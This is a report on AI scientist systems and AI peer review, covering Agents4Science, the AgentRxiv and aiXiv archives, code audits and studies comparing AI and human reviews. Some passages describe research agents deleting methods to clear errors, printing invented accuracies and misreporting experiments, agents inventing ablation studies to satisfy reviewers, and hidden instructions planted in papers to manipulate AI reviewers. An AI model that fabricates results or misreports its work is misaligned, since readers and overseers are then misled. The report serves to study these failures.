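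Gemini's review described one submission as "a groundbreaking paper that is technically flawless" and praised its evaluation as rigorous. The human expert noticed that the paper did not fully analyse its three datasets, and suspected that the authors either had not finished the experiments or had "cherry-picked" the positive results. The omission was visible and should have lowered the soundness score.

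The organisers used a separate program to check references by searching the web for each cited title. It found a match for every reference in 111 papers, about 44%. The other 142 had at least one reference that might not exist, although the search may have missed real sources that are hard to find. Another program found hidden or manipulative instructions to the AI reviewers in two papers, neither of which the conference accepted.

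People found some errors only by checking outside sources. In Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*, the economist Min Min Fong describes a study of car towing in San Francisco in which the AI kept giving the wrong date for a change in the city's rules. She found the error by looking up the original rule. An AI reviewer with only the paper would have had nothing to check the date against.

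Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, told Science News that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". She warned that technical skill can "mask poor scientific judgment". Her view of their correctness is mildly reassuring, but reviewers can miss faults in the code, as the workshop reviewers of Sakana AI's paper did.

### What the code audits found

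The organisers also had an AI agent audit the submitted code, and they link to the results from Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*. In the reports discussed here, the agent was Claude Code. It audited *BadScientist*, the study in which AI reviewers often accepted fabricated papers. Jiang and colleagues list a best-paper award from the conference on their project page, but Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) rates the submission "HIGH" risk. The report is dated 14 October, nine days after decisions were due, so it probably did not affect the paper's acceptance.

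Claude Code listed seven "red flags", which vary a great deal in quality.

| Red flag | Severity in the audit | Is it a real problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The submission contains no experimental results, only a link to another site | Critical | Yes |
| The code names four AI models that "do not exist" | Critical | No, all four existed |
| The fields for access keys are empty | High | No, authors should keep their keys private |
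| No code calculates the acceptance rates in the paper | High | Yes |
| The code contains instructions for fabricating papers | Medium | No, fabrication was the subject of the study |
| The generated papers contain invented results | Medium | No, for the same reason |
| The data for setting the acceptance thresholds are missing | Medium | Yes |

The four supposedly non-existent models were GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. OpenAI had released all of them between April and August 2025, and GPT-5 was one of the conference's own AI reviewers. The audit describes the models as missing from OpenAI's service "as of January 2025", which suggests that Claude Code relied on training data from before their release and treated it as current. A web search would have shown that the models existed.

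The mistake affected much of the report. Claude Code counted the model names again as inconsistencies between the paper and the code, told reviewers to ask whether they were typos, and suggested that the experiments had run on private systems that nobody could replicate. Its final assessment based the high rating on the missing results and the unusable model settings, and the second reason was false.

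The complaint about missing results does not depend on the model names. The results folder held only a note pointing to an anonymous hosting site, so the submission itself had no fabricated papers, reviews or scores to check. It also had no code to calculate the reported rates from the reviews. An outsider therefore could not use the submission to confirm the 82% acceptance rate or explain why one of the paper's percentages is impossible for the stated 100 papers. None of this suggests the results are false. Claude Code itself concluded that the code matched the paper's description and had probably produced the results on the other site.

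It is hard to know whether the rating would have been lower without the mistake. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 197 describes a similar gap, with web-page listings where the raw results should have been, but it rates that submission only "MEDIUM". The difference may be due to the false claim about model names, or to submission 197 having included code to calculate its results.

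The audits show other signs of unreliability. The one for submission 197 is dated 2024, and Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 157 is dated 15 October 2024, a year before the conference. The verdict on submission 157 is "MEDIUM-HIGH CONCERN", so the auditor apparently did not use one fixed scale. Claude Code also judged that the code for submission 197 "appears hand-written", although the conference required an AI to do the coding.

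An AI reviewer can make the same mistake about new models. The blog post on the conference's reviews credits AI reviewers with catching papers that cited "AI models that don't exist yet". Some of those catches may be correct, but in other cases the cited model may have been newer than the reviewer's training data.

Missing evidence is a common problem with AI-generated research. *Autonomous Research Agents* found that 83% of the AI scientist systems it surveyed release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds and records of each run. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 code repositories made by automated research agents and found that 92 did not contain enough evidence for a reliable check. In 79 of those, a dataset or trained model was unavailable. An audit like those at Agents4Science can at least reveal that such material is missing.

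### Archives that let every paper in

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes a shared server where AI agents upload papers and search for earlier ones. The server has no review step, so other agents can use a paper as soon as it is uploaded. After a conference, by contrast, people decide what to do with the accepted papers.

Schmidgall and Moor had Agent Laboratory write 40 papers in a row about how to prompt GPT-4o mini to solve more of the 500 problems in a mathematics benchmark. For each paper, the agents read five of their earlier papers from the archive and five from the ordinary literature. The best accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. When the agents could not read their earlier papers, accuracy stalled below 74%.

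Part of the rise may be luck, because 78.2% is the best of 40 results on the same 500 problems. But some of it is probably real, because the winning method also raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on three other benchmarks. On medical exam questions, for example, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 81.6%.

Some of the papers reported results that did not match the experiments. When code crashed, an automatic repair step sometimes deleted the core of the method to clear the error. In other cases the system wrote code that printed realistic accuracies based on random values. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the system's internal scoring contributed to the problem. An AI judge scored each draft by NeurIPS criteria and the system kept the highest-scoring one, which would favour papers with higher reported results.

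In one case, an agent planned a method that depended on changing a model's temperature, a setting that controls how varied its answers are. Some OpenAI models don't allow users to change this setting, so the agent got an error and deleted the setting from the code. It then wrote the paper as though the method had run as planned. The paper would have misled an agent that later read it, because nobody had tested the method it described.

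Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy figures, which makes those figures more trustworthy. But their archive, AgentRxiv, has no such check before agents read a paper.

Other archives also admit papers without judging the science. *ClawXiv* (2026) proposes one that would check that a submission's files are complete, the document compiles, the digital signature is valid and the content meets a basic safety standard. It would leave scientific quality to authors and readers. At clawRxiv, according to a third-party copy of its instructions, a paper goes live once a registered agent posts it. A list of such sites, *preprint servers of AI generated papers*, includes rxiVerse, which charges $19 per submission. The fee may discourage mass uploads, but it is not a check on whether a paper is right.

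### Archives with AI reviewers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*aiXiv*, 2025) describe an archive where five AI models vote on each submission and three votes are enough to publish it. They deliberately set the standard for papers just below that of a typical workshop. To test the process, they had an AI reviewer criticise ten papers from Sakana's AI Scientist and had the papers revised in response. The panel accepted one of the ten originals and seven of the revised versions.

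| Model | Originals accepted | Revised papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Three or more votes | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The panel was less diverse than it looked. Claude rejected every revised paper and DeepSeek accepted every one, so neither helped distinguish between papers. To be accepted, a paper needed votes from two of the other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Since Gemini voted for only two papers, at least five of the seven acceptances depended on both OpenAI models. AI reviewers also tend to notice the same things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that, in reviews of Nature-family papers, 21.0% of points overlapped between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3.1% between pairs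 of human reviewers.

The rise from one acceptance to seven could reflect better papers, more persuasive ones or both. In a separate comparison, two AI judges preferred the revised version in 90% and 95% of cases. When the revision came with the authors' letter about the changes, both judges preferred it every time. Zhang and colleagues note that such letters also improve human reviewers' impressions. A letter can help reviewers find real changes, but it can also lead them to expect an improvement. Zhang and colleagues describe the comparison as a test of clarity and structure, so it doesn't show whether the results were true.

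Zhang and colleagues also built a filter for hidden instructions to reviewers. It correctly classified 84.8% of 105 test papers, 36 of which contained such instructions. Labeling every paper clean would have been correct 66% of the time. They acknowledge that current AI scientist systems can't reliably do rigorous experiments without human oversight and that they ran their own tests only in simulated settings. A paper that wins the vote is published as "provisionally accepted" and can move up to "accepted" after enough outside reviews. By December 2025, the site offered an archive with AI or human peer review, according to the Open Access Tracking Project's *aiXiv* (2025).

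More recent projects also let agents build on each other's papers. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, a research environment with an "Archive Room". A reviewer agent judges each paper using instructions modelled on NeurIPS workshop guidelines, and later agents can read and cite the accepted papers. *Claw Institute* (2026), from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, lets agents publish claims and challenge each other's. *AiraXiv*, by Pan, Lu and colleagues, proposes an open platform where papers keep changing in response to feedback from people and AI systems. Feedback after publication could remove errors that the first review missed, if someone checks the evidence and alerts any agents that have already used the paper.

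### How accepted errors could spread

An illustrative calculation shows how much an imperfect reviewer might limit the spread of errors, though it doesn't describe any real archive. Suppose that 30% of new papers have flaws of their own, and that the reviewer accepts 52% of flawed papers and 83% of sound ones. These are the rates at which Sakana's Automated Reviewer accepted papers that ICLR 2025 had rejected and accepted, respectively.

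In the first round, 30 of 100 papers are flawed. On average, the reviewer accepts 15.6 of these and 58.1 of the 70 sound papers, so 21% of the accepted papers are flawed (15.6 ÷ 73.7).

Suppose that each paper in the next round relies on five accepted papers, and that a flawed source passes on its flaw with probability 0.1. A randomly chosen source is flawed with probability 0.21, so it passes on a flaw with probability 0.21 × 0.1 = 0.021. The chance that none of the five passes on a flaw is 0.979⁵, or about 90%. Of the 70 papers that would otherwise have been sound, about 7 inherit a flaw, which raises the flawed share of new papers from 30% to 37%.

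In general, if *a* is the flawed share of the accepted papers that a new round relies on,

flawed share of new papers = 1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0.1*a*)⁵

Repeating the two steps gives these results:

| Round | Flawed share of new papers | Flawed share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 21% |
| 2 | 37% | 27% |
| 3 | 39% | 29% |
| Eventually | about 40% | about 29% |

The shares level off because the reviewer rejects a larger share of flawed papers than of sound ones, and because most flawed sources don't pass on their flaws. If the archive accepted everything, as AgentRxiv does, the flawed share would level off at about 44% for both new and accepted papers. The reviewer therefore noticeably lowers the share of flawed papers in the archive, but new papers are still flawed almost as often as they would be without a reviewer.

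The result depends heavily on the probability of inheriting a flaw, which nobody has measured for these archives. With a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the flawed share levels off at about 78% of new papers and 69% of accepted ones. If agents or people found and removed half of the flawed accepted papers before anyone used them, the shares at a probability of 0.1 would level off lower, at about 35% and 14%.

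Two other assumptions are doubtful. ICLR rejects papers for many reasons, so the 52% may not apply to flawed research. The calculation also treats inherited flaws as no harder to detect than original ones. A reviewer might well miss them more often, since the paper agrees with a source the archive has already accepted.

### Evidence that errors do spread

Direct evidence is scarce. The AgentRxiv experiment comes closest, because it shows that some papers in such an archive contain invented results and that agents borrow from earlier papers, sometimes writing sequels such as "Meta-Mirror Prompting 2". But the experiment shows useful methods spreading, and false results may spread less easily. AgentRxiv tested every new method on the same 500 problems, so an agent that copied a method with an invented accuracy might find that it didn't work. An agent is more likely to accept a claim without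 testing it when the test would be expensive, as with a large training run.

Researchers could measure the spread directly by planting a paper with a known false result in a copy of an archive, letting agents work from the archive for several rounds, and counting how many later papers repeat or depend on the result. They could repeat the test with a reviewer, and again with agents that must rerun a method before building on it. The difference would replace the invented 0.1 in the calculation with a measured figure.

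## AI reviews compared with human reviews

How much harm an AI reviewer does in such an archive depends partly on whether human reviewers would have caught more flaws. Several groups have compared AI and human reviews of papers written by people, and the AI reviews often do better. But most of these studies looked at the reviewers' comments, and AI reviewers tend to do worse when researchers evaluate their scores.

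### Claude against well-paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for AI reviewers. It compares AI reviews with human reviews from rapidPeer, a service run by Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, where King and Worthington work. The service pays outside experts to read a faculty member's whole draft before it is submitted to a journal and write at least a page and a half of advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality, so the human reviews in the comparison were unusually good.

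King and Worthington used all 124 eligible papers from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews. The papers included statistical, mathematical and purely qualitative research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it had only the anonymised paper and the guidelines that the human reviewers had received. In the other, it had a prompt written for an AI reviewer and could search the web, and it ran about 12 searches per review.

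OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews. Using a judge from another company reduced the risk that a model would favour its own writing. GPT-5.5 judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it was picked both times. Three former journal editors also compared ten randomly chosen pairs. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the editors did not know an AI had written one review in each pair.

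| Judge | Comparisons | AI review preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with the two reviews only | 134 pairs | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, with the full paper as well | 134 pairs | At least 132 pairs |
| Three former editors | 30 judgements on 10 pairs | 26 judgements (87%) |

The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas the judge considered, including methods, weaknesses and sources. They made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews and cited no fabricated sources.

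The editors' preference is the least certain of these results. If their 30 judgements were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%, but the uncertainty is larger because all three editors read the same ten pairs. Even a rate of 70% would clearly favour the AI.

In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave objects that the judges did not have the papers, so they may have rewarded a review's form rather than its substance. King and Worthington's extra checks address much of this objection. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 almost always preferred the AI review when it also had the paper. The AI reviews also kept their advantage when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in an AI's style, and when they compared only reviews of similar length. But only the AI judge was tested with the full paper,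 so form may still have influenced the editors.

Musgrave's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the best human reviewers pick out the most important problems instead of listing everything, while a judge who works through a list of topics will favour the more complete review. This matters for flawed research because one fatal error can outweigh twenty sensible suggestions.

The low rate of incorrect claims isn't enough to judge the quality of reviews, because it doesn't count the problems a reviewer misses. A reviewer who overlooked a fatal error but wrote nothing false would have a rate of zero.

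The two researchers had no obvious stake in this result. King told Times Higher Education (*AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*) that they had expected to find good reasons for keeping human reviewers, and that rapidPeer will now have to change what it does. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

### What the Harvard result means for publication

"Better" in this experiment means more helpful to an author who is about to revise. The rapidPeer guidelines tell reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a journal or meets a particular standard. Turner points out that the results therefore don't address the other purpose of peer review, helping editors decide what to publish. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers.

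They warn that AI tends towards conventional ideas and "risks making the collective efforts of science more homogenous and ordinary". King also asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what counts as good science.

Nevertheless, they suggest that some journals could stop using human reviewers routinely. An author would run the paper through the journal's official AI prompt and submit the resulting review along with a reply to it. The editor could then get a second AI review using a private prompt, and call in a human reviewer only when necessary.

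Using one public and one private reviewer prompt would be risky for papers from AI scientist systems. A system could use the public prompt to revise a paper until the AI review raised no more objections. Miyai and colleagues found that an agent invented ablation studies in response to AI-generated requests for more of them. The private prompt would make it harder to tailor a paper to one reviewer, but a well-made table of invented results could pass review under both prompts.

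### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a much larger trial under real conditions. AAAI-26, a major AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 main-track papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating use of its models. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer.

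The system examined each paper in five stages: its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could search the web for related work and run Python code to check calculations. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it.

Authors, reviewers and the senior people who oversee them could rate AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows the AI reviews' largest advantages and all three of their disadvantages.

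| Quality of the review | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | Better by 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | Better by 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | Better by 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | Better by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | Better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | Worse by 0.38 |
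| Containing technical errors | Worse by 0.22 |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Worse by 0.11 |

Reviewers and senior committee members thought the two kinds of review found different things. Almost half (46.6%) agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. In the written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

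These ratings are weaker evidence than a blind comparison because everyone knew which review came from an AI. The respondents were also volunteers, and authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, although the conference had almost 23,000 such reviews.

The respondents thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors than the human ones, but King and Worthington found fewer incorrect claims in the AI reviews they studied. The AAAI reviews came from 2025 models and sometimes got equations and tables wrong, which could explain part of the difference. The two studies also measured different things, since the respondents gave their impressions while King and Worthington checked claims against the papers.

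Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on planted errors. They used a language model to insert errors into accepted papers from the previous year's conference, making 783 altered copies, and compared their system with a single review prompt.

| Where the planted error was | Altered copies | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
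| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The full system did better on every kind of error, but its final review sometimes omitted errors that an earlier stage had found. The stage devoted to significance identified 53% of significance errors, while the final review named only 45%. No human reviewers took the same test, so the test can't show whether the respondents were right to rate the AI higher at identifying technical errors.

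### Evidence from journals

King and Worthington cite two other 2026 comparisons, with opposite results. Rajakumar and colleagues compared reviews of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors at a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews were written by AI. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

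The two results need not contradict each other, because the first concerns the substance of reviewers' points and the second concerns editors' opinions of the reviews. A fluent, well-organised review could earn a high rating even if it addressed fewer issues. The results may also depend on which models were used, as they did in the planted-error tests.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* offers a comparison more favourable to AI, based on scientists' judgements of reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. On the project's website, Carnegie Mellon University reports that GPT-5.2's review matched or exceeded the top-rated human review on 48.6% of papers, compared with about 30% for each of the other two models. If each paper had three human reviewers, a fourth, equally good reviewer would beat the best of them only a quarter of the time, so GPT-5.2's result is impressive,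 although it includes ties.

In a 2008 study, 607 human reviewers read clinical trial papers with flaws deliberately added to the methods, such as faulty randomisation, and found 27% of the flaws. A team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California recently gave 15 language models the same kind of test. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the flaws and the weakest found more than half, according to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report on the team's preprint.

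Memorisation probably doesn't explain the result. The models could have learned about the 2008 test papers during training, but detection rates reached 99% in a further test on 58 trials published in 2026.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the human reviewers. Nobody had told them to list every flaw, and some may have stopped after finding one serious enough for rejection. A reviewer who does this gives the editor the right advice but has a low detection rate. The models also benefited from modern clinical trial guidelines, some of which did not exist in 2008. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that current models are better than a typical reviewer at finding flaws that an attentive reader can see in the text.

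### Scores that hardly change

AI reviewers compare less favourably with human reviewers when they have to give scores. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clearly rejected papers, 5.4 to borderline ones and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones. The two models tested, which also missed most planted errors, each gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2 when working from the text alone. With figures included, Qwen's averages rose to between 7.5 and 8.1, and the 8.1 went to a group that human reviewers had scored only 5.6.

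The human scores look better here than they should, because the researcher used them to sort the papers into groups. Some papers had high or low scores partly by luck, so a second set of human reviewers would not reproduce the full gap of 3.4 points. If two individual reviews have a correlation of ρ, the average scores of two panels with *k* reviewers each have a correlation of

*k*ρ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

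With four reviewers per panel and the correlation of 0.264 from Hatzel and colleagues, the formula gives 0.59. A second human panel should therefore score the accepted papers about 0.59 × 3.4 = 2.0 points above the rejected ones. The models, working from text alone, still did far worse, with a gap of at most 0.2 points.

Adding an AI editor did not help. Qwen read each paper and its two reviews, then decided whether to accept the paper. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same as a rule that accepted every paper with an average score of at least 6. Both methods probably accepted almost every paper, since average scores were around 7 even for bad papers. The study had 165 papers, and 60.6% of 165 is 100, so accepting every paper would have done equally well if the conference had accepted 100.

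These were older open models, and others score differently. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. They calculated how far each model's scores were above or below the human average for the same papers.

| Model | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.50 | +1.81 | +2.43 |
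| GPT-5.4 | −0.45 | −0.54 | Not stated |

Most of the models scored papers too high, but GPT-5.4 scored the ICLR papers slightly lower than human reviewers did, so AI reviewers do not inevitably inflate scores.

The average gap between AI and human scores does not measure whether an AI reviewer can tell good papers from bad. Suppose human reviewers give a sound paper 7 and a flawed one 3. An AI reviewer that gives them 9 and 5 scores both two points higher but still separates them by four points, and an editor could correct for this by raising the acceptance threshold. Another AI reviewer that gives both papers 5 has an average gap of zero but is useless for deciding between them. Li, Xiong and colleagues report that the models overrated weaker submissions in particular, which raising the threshold can't fully correct.

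Some AI reviewers are better at telling strong papers from weak ones. Sakana's Automated Reviewer, for example, agrees with ICLR's decisions about as well as human committees agree with each other. But Shen and co-authors (2026) concluded in *JMIR AI* that current open-source models' accept or reject decisions are too inaccurate for independent review, though the models could help with preliminary sorting.

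### How good comments can come with uninformative scores

An AI reviewer can write better comments than a person and still give worse scores, because a score depends on how much each problem matters. For example, an AI reviewer might make ten comments on the version of the bird-song paper in which the reported numbers of recordings don't add up. In nine of them it asks for things like a test with traffic noise or a definition of a symbol, and in the tenth it points out the mismatch.

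All ten comments are correct and useful to the author, and a judge might reasonably prefer this review to a shorter human one. But the tenth comment describes a flaw that may make the paper's main result worthless, while the other nine are about small improvements. If the reviewer in effect takes 0.3 points off a starting score of 10 for each comment, the paper gets a 7, the same score as a sound paper with ten small problems.

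There is some evidence that AI reviewers have difficulty judging the significance of problems. Respondents at AAAI-26 said that the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues, and Biswas and colleagues list this difficulty among the system's weaknesses. *PRISM* found that AI critiques were similar for accepted and rejected papers. In the *BadScientist* experiment, reviewers sometimes suspected fabrication but still gave an accepting score.

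The topics that AI reviewers choose may also help explain why they accept flawed papers. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that many models devoted a larger share of their criticism to reproducibility than people did, and that nearly all devoted a smaller share to clarity. Requests for more detail about experimental settings are useful, but reviewers can make them about almost any paper, so they do little to distinguish good papers from bad ones.

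An AI reviewer could be more useful to an editor if it had to state whether each problem it found was fatal to the paper's main claim. The editor could then give one fatal problem more weight than nine small ones. The reviewer might still misjudge which problems are fatal, so this would need testing on papers with known faults.

### Papers from AI scientist systems

None of these comparisons set out to test papers from AI scientist systems or papers with fabricated results. King and Worthington used drafts by university faculty. Some of the AAAI-26 submissions may have been largely AI-written, but Biswas and colleagues do not report separate results for them. The planted errors were in papers about real research.

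Fabrication could also make King and Worthington's measure of accuracy misleading. They checked each review's claims against the manuscript, which is a sensible way to catch reviewers who misread a paper. But if a reviewer wrote that the bird-song program "correctly identified 96% of unseen recordings", the claim would match the manuscript and count as correct, even though the program had trained on those recordings. A reviewer who doubted the 96% without evidence from the text might even score lower for accuracy.

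Agents4Science comes closest to a direct comparison. After reading the human experts' reviews, its organisers rejected 39% of the papers that the AI reviewers had passed. But nobody established which of those papers contained false results.

The reviews of Sakana AI's workshop paper suggest that human reviewers may not do much better than AI reviewers on such papers. The clinical-trial result suggests that an AI reviewer might even catch more of the faults visible in the text than human reviewers do.

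### What conferences allow

In a *Nature* survey cited by Li, Xiong and colleagues, more than half of researchers said they use AI tools when reviewing, often against the rules. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites an estimate that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews (about 15,900) were entirely AI-generated. Pangram Labs produced the estimate with its own detector, so it has an interest in people trusting the result. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, these errors would account for at most about 760 of the flagged reviews. But Li, Xiong and colleagues also cite earlier research in which detectors could not reliably identify AI-written reviews without too many false alarms.

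AAAI-26 provided an official AI review but left the scores and decisions to people. ICML 2026 has two policies on AI use and permits some reviewers to use language models that keep submissions confidential. It also rejected papers whose authors had broken its rules by using AI when reviewing other papers. ICLR 2026 treats hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct, which protects even unapproved AI-assisted reviews from one kind of manipulation.
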